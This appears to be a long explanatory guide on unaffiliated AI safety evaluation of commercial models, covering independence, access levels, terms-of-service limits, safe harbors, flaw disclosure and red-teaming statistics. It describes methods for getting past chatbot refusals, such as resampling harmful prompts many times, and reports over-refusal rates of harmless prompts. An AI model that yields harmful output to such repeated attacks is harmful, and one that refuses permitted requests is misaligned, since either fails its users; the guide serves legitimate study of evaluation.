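# AI safety projects run by people outside the companies: how they are produced, governed and judged

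## What unaffiliated AI safety projects are and what they publish

An unaffiliated AI safety project is safety work on a commercial AI product by people the product's developer does not employ, pay or commission. The developer is the company that trains the model or sells the product built on it, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Anthropic for Claude. University groups, small nonprofits and individuals working alone with an ordinary account run these projects. Readers see the results alongside what the developers publish about themselves.

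A developer normally publishes two kinds of safety document. A system card, which some companies call a model card, comes out with a new model and describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework covers all of the company's models and sets out which risks the company watches, how much risk is too much, and what the company must do when a risk reaches that level. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, which has a threshold called High for dangerous capability in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

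The developer writes both documents and mostly chooses what goes into them. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies largely control what testers assess, who the testers are, who pays them, what the public sees and how the results are interpreted. System cards mention results, often with little explanation of how the company reached them. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that "transparency is quite poor overall right now".

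A company that asks for outside advice still decides whether to follow it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff trained versions of it for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve, and asked outside assessors to criticise the method. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company changed its procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. This was a decent way to treat the advice, but OpenAI alone decided on each recommendation.

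Outsiders can review a company's safety claims and disagree in public. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed that section using non-public material from Anthropic. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion. METR was criticizing the argument, so the risk may still have been low.

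Outsiders may also know things that a developer's staff do not. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in February 2025 in which government AI safety institutes tested models in ten languages. Kenya's institute annotated and analysed the Kiswahili answers. Some models failed by attaching a disclaimer and then giving part of the harmful instructions anyway, which an English-speaking test team could easily miss.

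Unaffiliated projects usually test models late and without deep access. None of the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied documents access to a model before release or to the internals of a proprietary one, so their evidence arrived after the developer had decided to release the model. Invited testers get access earlier, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report that their access and information are often limited and that they often have little time.

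### Three kinds of document

A *test report* describes a set of tests and how a named product behaved under them. For example, METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks and listed the access it had received from OpenAI. A single author's 2025 test of xAI's Grok 4 is a much smaller example.

A *scorecard* rates companies against published criteria, usually using public documents. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit, also sent the companies a survey. In its response, OpenAI named the outside organizations that had tested its o3 model. AI Lab Watch had far fewer people working on its ratings.

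A *safety framework* by outsiders describes what developers should do. For example, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer's report should disclose about its chemical and biological tests, which is one part of a full framework. Its lead author is listed as "Independent".

These documents have different weaknesses. A test report can be false, or true only for the version and settings tested. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model should be reviewed again when the developer deploys an update, and should not automatically be applied to other users or settings. A scorecard based on public documents can favor the company that publishes the most, regardless of what its engineers do. A framework makes no factual claims about products, so tests can't directly refute it, but it can set thresholds that nobody can measure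 or assign duties that nobody has accepted.

Small projects often combine different kinds of work in one publication. For example, an author might test one chatbot over a weekend, find faults in it, and then propose a twelve-point framework for the whole industry. Even if the tests are sound, they may provide almost no support for the framework.

### The range of outsiders

Any outsider benefits from knowing who pays for the work, who grants access to the model, and who must approve the text before it is published.

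| Outsider | Who pays | Who grants access | Who approves publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluator (works inside the company) | The developer, or the evaluator's own donors | The developer, to internal systems and staff | The evaluator, subject to the developer's redactions; with newer partners, sometimes the developer |
| Paid contractor | The developer, in money or free model use | The developer, under a nondisclosure agreement | The developer |
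| Invited nonprofit | Donors, with free model use from the developer | The developer, under a nondisclosure agreement | Often the developer |
| University group | The university, grants, sometimes a developer's credits | Nobody, beyond the terms of the public product | The authors |
| Small unaffiliated group | Its members or a grant | Nobody, beyond the terms of the public product | The group |
| Single author | The author | Nobody, beyond the terms of the public product | The author |

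The contractor's terms are the best documented, because OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment, in cash or in credits for using its models, and says that payment never depends on the result. Some assessors decline it. One excerpt requires the assessor to submit any publication for written approval. Another exempts non-commercial research from approval if it concerns versions that OpenAI has already released to the public. Outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are confidential.

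Evaluators that refuse payment from AI companies still depend on them for access to models. The nonprofit METR says on its site, in *Featured Research*, that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, but that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens, meaning free use of their models. METR has also disclosed, as NPR reported, that such benefits incentivize "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed on five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluation conditions, at least twenty are often necessary.

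Embedded evaluators, new in autumn 2026, get more access, on terms that vary. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes six METR employees working inside Anthropic. The company cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrow redactions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team, decides each request for more access and bars results about internal-only models. Transluce takes no payment and will report publicly which requests OpenAI declined.

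A university project can get both its funding and its approval from within the university. SAfriSenti, a South African language benchmark, had no external funding and relied on its institutions' own hardware, some rented cloud computing and volunteer annotators. The other common arrangement is to use resources supplied by a company whose models are being tested. Uhura, a benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with free credits from OpenAI. Both teams led the design of their own work.

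Small groups and single authors often work without running a model. The Kenyan company Qhala used public documents to write a critique of HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the newsletter writer thezvi compared the announced terms for OpenAI's four embedded assessors with chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access and concluded that they fell well short. Neither piece required permission or special access. But when such an author tests a live product, the developer can close the account, and Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

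### What counts as independent evaluation

Adan and colleagues give the most useful definition because it requires more than financial independence. It sets three necessary conditions. First, evaluators must be able to use their own judgement on methods and on what the results mean, and to communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies computing and model access. Second, they must be able to run the tests and repeat them. Third, their institution must be able to keep assessing over time.

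The mention of suppliers matters because a team with no tie to the company under test may still run everything on another company's cloud credits, which expire and which the provider need not renew. Such a team can publish one honest paper and then be unable to check whether the next version of the model has the same fault.

The paper applies the definition to its twelve African projects. It rates two as highly independent, SAfriSenti and a speech-recognition benchmark by Sunbird AI in Uganda, and both controlled their resources as well as the design of the work. No project that controlled only the design was rated above partial independence. The paper acknowledges that this link is partly built into its definitions and that twelve cases can show a pattern but are too few for a statistical result. Its coding is also generous to grants, counting a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own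 resource because the funder cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period. But grants end, and none of the twelve projects documents a permanent team with its own computing and a mandate of several years.

Read strictly, the third condition excludes nearly every project, including most university research, so it works better as a scale. A single author testing a chatbot from a private account meets the first condition easily, meets the second until the developer retires that version of the model, and meets the third for as long as the author keeps testing. A reader can believe the author's results from March but has no reason to expect the author to repeat the test in September.

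### Independence, competence and authority

In everyday use, "independence" has the narrower meaning of having no stake in the result. Readers tend to confuse it with competence, the ability to do the work, and with authority, the power to make somebody act on it. Developers distinguish independence from competence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as separate requirements, and its independence requirement excludes evaluators who hold equity in the company.

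Qhala was not accountable to anyone for its critique of HealthBench, but HealthBench's developers did not have to reply to it. Adan and colleagues class Qhala's autonomy as "intellectual rather than operational", because it could not carry out the alternative it proposed without infrastructure that other people controlled.

Commercial evaluators can be competent without having independence or authority. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, to attack its models in search of faults and to test their safeguards. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic funds the work directly. It also reports that more than 100 AI researchers signed a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Faculty's engineers may be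 excellent, but according to NPR, Accenture does have such business, because it promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. On authority, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that the safety of its models remains Anthropic's own responsibility.

The developer's management has the clearest authority, because it decides whether a product ships, and it also has the most at stake in that decision. Public bodies can have authority while relying on methods designed by others. The EU's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, but in a joint exercise in July 2025 it ran tests that other institutes had designed. The records do not show whether it could have designed its own. Official recognition does not always bring authority. California's 2026 law lets the state designate verification organisations but does not require any developer to hire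 one.

METR's review of the Risk Report was competent and fairly independent, but it had no authority, so Anthropic was free to disagree and carry on. Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, dispute METR's independence, pointing to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Some ties are hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. It is therefore harder to establish that outsiders with no connections have the necessary skill, although they are easy to clear of conflicts of interest.

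Competence is also specific to a subject, so a good record in cybersecurity is little evidence of competence in biology. At a 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Lama Ahmad of OpenAI pointed out that there is no clear framework for telling which evaluators are trustworthy and in what areas.

### What a statement of non-affiliation does

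Most unaffiliated documents carry a line such as "The authors have no affiliation with OpenAI, and OpenAI has not endorsed this document." This line concerns only the authors' independence. It doesn't show whether they know how to test a model, and it doesn't oblige anyone to respond.

The statement "not affiliated with OpenAI" only partly answers whether a project is independent. METR could truthfully have put such a line at the head of its GPT-5.6 Sol report. It instead disclosed that it worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff required review and approval of the text. Readers need to know about that requirement to judge what might be missing. An outsider may also have interests opposed to the developer's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects, with some force, that OpenAI approves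 many of the people who will assess it and can choose which employees they speak to. The magazine discloses at the foot of the article that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The merit of the objection depends on the published terms, which anyone can check, but "not affiliated with OpenAI" would have been a poor description of the magazine's position.

The line should also stop people from mistaking the document for the developer's own. Small projects run this risk because they tend to put the product's name in the title and copy the layout of a system card. Someone who receives such a file without its context may read an outsider's failure rate as a company's admission. A more dangerous mistake is to see a "safety framework" for a named chatbot and assume that the chatbot already has the safeguards listed. A statement on the last page prevents neither mistake, so it belongs beside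 the title. A framework also needs a sentence there saying that the developer has not adopted it.

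## Getting access to a commercial model and testing it within the rules

The claims an outside author can make about a product depend on how the author accessed it. Someone using ChatGPT sees answers shaped by OpenAI's hidden instructions and filters. If a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, can be downloaded, an author can study and alter the model itself.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels. With black-box access, a tester sends requests and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gave to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It also lets the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen data. White-box access adds a full view of the model's internal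 activity and much more freedom in how to retrain it. The scheme is for evaluators whom a developer invites to test a model before release. It ranks testing the released product, which is what unaffiliated authors usually do, below black-box access.

### The forms of access

The consumer app is the cheapest route and the only one that shows what ordinary users see. It can support a claim such as "on 3 March a new free account got harmful instructions in 9 of 50 attempts". But the tester can't control the settings and may not know which version of the model answered. Refusals are also hard to interpret. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that an outsider often cannot tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined it or the interface cut off the answer. A refusal rate measured in the app therefore describes the app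 as a whole and is weak evidence about the model itself.

The public programming interface, or API, lets the author's own software send requests and store the replies. The author can usually name the model version, hold the settings constant and run the same prompt a hundred times. Some APIs also offer a little grey-box access. In early 2024 OpenAI's returned probabilities for the five most likely next tokens. Token probabilities let a tester estimate how likely an answer is without counting how often it appears in repeated samples. Microsoft's cloud service has let customers fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-4o.

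Results from the API may not apply to the app, which may have different instructions and filters. API tests are also much better at proving that a fault exists than at proving that it doesn't. Charnock and colleagues note that sampling cannot efficiently cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off. The safeguards on a released model can also hide its capabilities, and limits on the number of requests can keep a sample too small for statistics. If a model refuses all of an author's requests for weapons instructions, the author can report that these prompts failed, but would need much deeper access to show that the model cannot help build a weapon.

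Downloadable weights remove most of these limits. The author runs the model on a private or rented machine, can keep the same version indefinitely, and can use white-box methods that closed products do not allow. Longpre and colleagues say Meta's Llama models are popular with testers partly because a person who runs the model at home has no account that a company could close. Government institutes have also used such models, including Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in their joint test of ten languages. Tests on downloaded weights can support a claim about what a determined user could make the model do, since that user can download the same file. They are weak evidence about a hosted chatbot from the same company, which may run a different model behind filters nobody outside has seen. A licence still applies, and Llama 2's ended the user's rights if the model's outputs were used in intellectual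 property litigation.

Researcher programmes mostly supply API credits, and sometimes earlier or deeper access. Researchers can run more tests, but they usually see no more of the model than a paying customer does. Admission is uncertain, and Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees helps and that applicants without connections may hear nothing back. Those admitted may still be limited in what they can test. Under the terms that Adan and colleagues collected in December 2025, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic still applied to members of their programmes.

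Deep access, meaning access to a model's internals and to the developer's documents and staff, lets an evaluator test explanations that outsiders can otherwise only guess at. An evaluator who has the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, can check whether a failure to answer comes from those instructions or from a lack of ability. The developer's test transcripts can help show whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given British and American government testers several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that screen requests and answers, along with details of how the safeguards work. As of January 2026, before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic, no outside evaluator had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

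### Access levels and the EU Code

Charnock and colleagues combine depth of access, information and time into three levels, AL1 to AL3. They match these to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators and names three standards that could meet it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time | Standard in the Code |
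|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without safety training, the model's written reasoning, and a switch to turn filters off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, safeguards and how well the filters perform, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | AL1, plus tool and sampling settings and a detailed account of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
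| AL3 | AL2, plus full internal activity, custom retraining and direct access to the filters | AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

An ordinary API customer does not have even AL1 access, because the company keeps its filters on and doesn't offer the version without safety training. An author who tested through the public API should say so and not use the level numbers. Invited evaluators often get less than AL1 access too. Apollo, a nonprofit evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute had access to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week.

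The match with the Code is the researchers' own reading, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they relied on public information about what companies provide. The Code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. The Code does not entitle everyone who wants to test a model to AL1 access.

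### Who controls the test and who controls the resources

Whoever grants access can also attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Adan and colleagues built their PAAI framework to describe this dependence. It covers power (who controls the evaluation), access (the terms on which the evaluator can use models and computing), adequacy (whether the work is rigorous enough and fits the place it describes) and independence (their three-part standard of free judgement, repeatable tests and continuity).

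They usefully divide power into two kinds. *Design authority* is control over what to test, which harms count and how to score the answers, while *infrastructure authority* covers the computing, data, money and model access needed for the test. They call a team's position extractive collaboration if it has neither, dependent innovation if it has only design authority, and constrained independence if it has both, since such a team is usually still short of resources. Some teams only run tests that others designed.

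Of the twelve African projects in the study, four were extractive, five dependent and three constrained. Two of the cases suggest that money matters, but less than one might expect. In one of the extractive projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied fetal ultrasound scans to a Barcelona team, which designed the study and did all the analysis in Spain. The work ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the cost of hardware doesn't explain why the hospitals were left out. Sunbird AI's speech-recognition study, one of the two that rated high on independence, used only about 20 hours on powerful processors.

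The same split appears among governments. Adan and colleagues coded the roles of ten institutes in three joint tests between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each test also ran the models. For the July 2025 test, Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Canada, a rich country, also has no recorded model runs, so national income doesn't fully explain the split. The records can't show whether Kenya or Canada chose its role.

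The study has weaker evidence for its suggestion that automated graders disagree with human reviewers more often in languages whose speakers have little control over the tools. In the July exercise, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little such control, but the researchers do not claim that one caused the other. The study's appendix also contains a counterexample from February 2025, when disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, although Japan was a co-lead. These figures give an author good reason to check an automated grader separately in each language, but they are poor evidence about why it fails.

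A single author who writes a set of tests and runs them on a company's credits is doing dependent innovation. The credits may lapse, and an author who hopes for more has a reason to choose a subject that is easier on the provider, even if the provider makes no threats. None of the programmes in the study renews automatically, and none of the commercial ones discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. IrokoBench, a benchmark for African languages, had to combine five short-term sources of support.

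Authors can rely less on donated credits by making their central result cheap enough to repeat without them. AfroBench, which covers 64 African languages, has a smaller version, released so that others could run it at lower cost. An author can similarly design a short core test and use donated credits for the extras. Saving every output preserves the evidence if access is lost, and including a model with downloadable weights keeps part of the work repeatable whatever the companies decide. Authors who pay for their own access no longer depend on credits, but on a closed product the company still controls the account.

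### How terms of service restrict testing

A company's usage policy lists what customers may not do with its model. It generally bars requests for a range of undesirable outputs, including many that are legal. The terms of service make the policy binding, so if a customer breaks it, the company may close the account or sue for breach of contract. Safety testing soon conflicts with these rules, because testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech requires asking it to.

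Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies in early 2024: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. Several ran bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security faults, or promised not to pursue security researchers. Most of these promises covered traditional security problems such as account break-ins, but not safety testing such as getting round a model's refusals. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" over who was acting in good faith. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the researchers found an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

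Cohere's policy was an exception because it allowed deliberate stress testing, provided that the tester reported any forbidden output immediately and used it only to document the result.

Companies did enforce these rules against researchers, though unevenly. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that, to its authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The paper withholds most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers cannot check them. It does describe the case of the artist Reid Southen, one of its authors, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended without warning over his work on plagiarism by its image generator. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and bans on his payment cards and email addresses made it hard to open a new account.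 By contrast, the paper describes OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

Research that never happened is harder to measure. Longpre and co-authors report that testers choose milder subjects, or show their most sensitive findings only to friends. Their evidence is informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, which they call an imperfect sample. The sample leaves out people whom the rules deterred completely, so it may well understate the effect.

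### Legal and technical safe harbors

Two US laws could give a company grounds to sue beyond breach of contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows civil suits against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed the access they have. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) allows civil suits against people who bypass technical locks on copyrighted work. Applying these laws to a prompt that tricks a chatbot is complicated. Longpre and colleagues give no example of an AI company suing a safety researcher, but security researchers have faced legal action under the CFAA, and an individual has little money to fight a test case.

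Their proposal has two parts, both voluntary for companies. Under the *legal safe harbor*, a company promises not to threaten or sue anyone who does good-faith research and follows its disclosure rules. The company treats the research as authorized under the computer fraud law, makes no DMCA claim, and waives any of its terms that would forbid the work. If someone else sues the researcher, the company states that the research was done in good faith. The most important condition is that the company cannot be the only judge of good faith.

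The *technical safe harbor* covers account suspensions, because a promise not to sue is of limited use to someone who has lost their account. Under it, the company makes all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offers a transparent appeal, and restores accounts it suspended wrongly. It also agrees not to limit research merely because the results may hurt its interests. To run this fairly, the company could let universities or nonprofits decide who gets research access, or have an independent reviewer hear appeals.

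Neither half protects anyone from prosecution. Asking a model for certain material, especially images and video, can be a crime whatever the researcher's purpose, and no company can waive criminal law. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but its definition of that research concerns security flaws and doesn't easily cover tests for bias or bad medical advice.

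Longpre and colleagues say that a safe harbor should depend on how people behave rather than on who they are. The legal half of their proposal works that way, but the technical half, as they sketch it, also depends on affiliation. Researchers register a plan in advance, and when the company's systems flag an account, staff check whether its owner belongs to a recognised research institution, whether the violations fit the plan, and whether the owner has followed the disclosure rules. A single author with no institution fails the first check however careful the work is. The realistic solution is to find a university or established nonprofit willing to vouch for the project.

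### Would safe harbors shelter bad actors?

The main objection to companies protecting researchers is that anyone caught extracting weapons instructions or building a fraud tool can claim to have been doing research. The affiliation check is there because of this objection.

The reply is that protection depends on conduct, which people can judge afterwards. A fraudster who reported nothing, harmed users or broke the law has not met the conditions and can still be suspended or sued. The company still has a duty to prevent misuse. Longpre and colleagues add that the current rules discourage honest testers from looking at weaknesses that malicious users already exploit.

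This is a good answer for the legal half, because a court can look at what somebody did months ago. It is less convincing for the technical half, because companies suspend accounts partly to stop harm as it happens, and a later review does not undo what a protected account did in the meantime. Requiring registration and institutional backing reduces that risk but excludes people who have no institution. The researchers concede that their proposal needs to engage more fully with counterarguments and offer more evidence on the trade-offs.

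### What companies and lawmakers have adopted

OpenAI acted first, in late January 2024. After reading a draft of the proposal, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues considered this the closest to a full legal safe harbor among the seven companies, though they found its scope unclear. The word "academic" is a problem for an author outside a university.

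In June 2023 Jonathan Weiss made a separate attempt through copyright law, petitioning the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 for research into bias in generative AI. The government declined in October 2024, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control over accounts and terms of use, which an exemption would not change. Anyone testing a hosted product therefore relies mainly on the company's permission for protection.

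The EU Code includes something close to both parts of the proposal. Under Measure 3.5, companies that sign the Code give a number of independent evaluators access to released models. They also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or publications, as long as the evaluators keep to stated conditions. But the companies choose the evaluators, so someone who opens an account and starts testing may not be covered.

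Terms change often, and a safe harbor protects only what its current wording covers. An author should read the usage policy, the terms of service and any disclosure policy on the day testing starts, and keep dated copies. If the terms plainly forbid the planned test, the author can ask for written permission, use downloadable weights instead, or accept that the company may close the account. Asking doesn't always work. Longpre and colleagues emailed OpenAI about research exemptions and received no reply.

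### Reporting a flaw

Both safe harbors require researchers to disclose flaws responsibly. The procedure comes from software security, where a researcher tells the company about a weakness and gives it time to fix the flaw before telling the public.

1. Test only the systems that the company's policy covers, and do not disrupt the service or other people's use of it. If private data appears, stop, report it at once and delete all copies.
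2. Record the evidence while it is fresh: the product and version, the date, the settings, the exact prompts and full outputs, and how many attempts failed as well as how many succeeded.
3. Report promptly through the company's own channel. Explain how to reproduce the flaw and who could suffer from it, and give the date on which publication is planned.
4. Keep the details confidential for the agreed period, usually 90 days.
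5. Publish the finding, what the company did about it, and whether the flaw was still there on a second test. Leave out details whose release would break the law, and consider leaving out working prompts that would mostly help attackers.

Delaying publication clearly makes sense for a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, but less so for a finding that a chatbot gives worse medical advice in Kiswahili than in English. Publishing that finding early warns users and doesn't help attackers. The Hacking Policy Council, which lobbies for security researchers, has argued that the same disclosure norms should eventually extend to AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Until companies agree on this, an author who wants a safe harbor's protection has to follow its waiting period even when the delay seems pointless.

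A company may also try to prolong the wait before publication. For evaluators covered by the EU Code, a signatory normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. Other authors are better off proposing a publication date in their first message to the company, before anyone disputes the result. Publication can still lead to a lawsuit or a subpoena.

Reporting a flaw is more complicated for language models than for ordinary software, where a bug usually belongs to one vendor. A prompt that defeats one company's model may also defeat its competitors' models and every product built on them. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) recommends a standard form for AI flaw reports, disclosure programmes that cover more than security and include legal protection, and shared infrastructure for passing a report to everyone it affects. A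 lone author can already follow the first recommendation by sending every affected company the same report, with the same evidence and publication date.

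## Testing a commercial product and writing the report

Most outside test reports on chatbots come from red teaming, which means trying to make a system behave harmfully to find its faults. The headline figure is usually the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the system fulfils. One person with paid accounts and some code can now produce such figures for several companies' models every week. Whether these figures support a claim about a product depends mostly on what the author decides before testing and checks afterwards.

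### One author, seven models, nine runs

*Responsible AI Model Evaluations* (Naik, 2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google between 10 April and 22 May 2026. The paper describes a nine-week study, but according to its dates the nine runs took place within six weeks, three of them in the first five days. In each run an automated pipeline sent 500 prompts to every model then in the study: 400 adversarial prompts from 22 risk categories and 100 harmless ones that a model ought to answer. All came from RedBench, a public collection of 29,362 prompts that merges 37 older test sets.

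Two automatic judges graded the answers. The "RegexJudge" searches for fixed text patterns, such as personal data or malware code. The "NeuralJudge" is an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Naik used Claude Haiku, a small Anthropic model, which labelled each answer safe, unsafe or an over-refusal, scored its severity and added a sentence of reasoning. A pattern match always overrode Haiku's verdict.

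The 26,500 evaluations produced 1,269 successful attacks and 422 refusals of harmless prompts. The study gives no confidence intervals, so the ones in this table were calculated from its counts.

| Model | Runs | Successful attacks | Attack success rate | 95% interval | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 91 of 2,400 | 3.79% | 3.1–4.6% | 16.33% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 80 of 2,000 | 4.00% | 3.2–5.0% | 1.20% |
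| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 | 190 of 3,600 | 5.28% | 4.6–6.1% | 1.00% |
| GPT-4o | 9 | 204 of 3,600 | 5.67% | 5.0–6.5% | 7.67% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 209 of 3,600 | 5.81% | 5.1–6.6% | 0.78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 192 of 2,400 | 8.00% | 7.0–9.2% | 18.33% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 9 | 303 of 3,600 | 8.42% | 7.6–9.4% | 13.67% |

Requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons succeeded most often, at 35.41% on average, followed by those about cybersecurity threats other than malware, at 21.99%. Naik concludes that Anthropic's models best balance safety and usefulness, that the weakness on weapons requests is systemic, and that the rankings are stable despite the noise.

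The disclaimer is more cautious. It states that the results describe only the models' behaviour on RedBench under standardised conditions and are not a comprehensive measure of safety in every deployment. It warns that model updates, changes to the companies' interfaces and random sampling may alter the results. It also disclaims any affiliation with the three companies.

This is a better design than many small projects have. It measures refusals of harmless prompts, and the code, data and logs are public. Most of the problems described below were found only because the study published enough numbers for an outsider to do the calculations.

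### Choosing the claim, the product and the prompts

The first step is to write down a claim that the results could contradict, such as "Through the API on 22 May, this version fulfilled more than 5% of requests of this kind", rather than something as vague as "This chatbot is unsafe". The UK's AI Security Institute goes further, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Its staff write and approve the methods, the scoring rules and a draft report before they start work on a new model, leaving only the final prompts and settings open. A single author gets much of the same benefit by posting a dated plan, which makes it hard to test 22 categories and then present the worst one as the study's original subject.

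The record should also describe the product, giving the exact version name, the date, whether the tester used the app or the API, the system prompt, any tools the model could use, and the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. The system prompt is easy to forget and can change the results a lot. *Model Evaluation for Responsible AI*, the dashboard of Naik's project, mentions that every model received the same "baseline safety system prompt". This makes the models easier to compare, but the results then describe how they behave under safety instructions that the tester wrote.

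Testers need to check supposedly harmful prompts one by one, because many in public test sets are not harmful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, examined a set of 160 prompts written to violate AI companies' usage policies. Some "adult content" prompts asked for things like an explanation of how paid websites work. Only one of the ten "political activities" prompts would clearly have led to a breach of OpenAI's policy if the model had complied. A high success rate on such prompts is evidence that the test is badly written.

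Some of the harmless prompts should sound dangerous, since an overcautious model gets those wrong. An author also needs to consider who would send the harmful ones. If the concern is inexperienced users, AISI suggests taking the wording from real conversations with them. Public test sets are a poor substitute. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared two popular ones, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that they barely resembled ordinary use. The test sets may still resemble real attacks, but nobody outside the companies has a large public collection of real attacks for comparison.

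Anyone who adjusts prompts until they work should do so on a separate set and keep the test set untouched. Otherwise the final rate partly measures how long the author worked on the test prompts.

### Repeating the prompts

A chatbot can refuse a request one day and fulfil it the next, so a single answer is poor evidence of how it responds to a prompt. Repeating each prompt gives better evidence, but testers then have to choose whether to report the share of all answers that were harmful or the share of prompts that produced at least one harmful answer. The second figure is always at least as high and can be far higher.

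Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates. One attack method got a single final answer per prompt, while the other got 392 and needed only one success. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. They also tested repetition alone by sending unmodified harmful prompts to an older Llama model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the elaborate attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a different judge.

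Both ways of counting are legitimate. An ordinary user can learn what to expect from the share of answers, and a company can learn what a patient attacker could get from the share of prompts. But the numerator and denominator must match. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of bad responses, so readers cannot work out the rate per answer.

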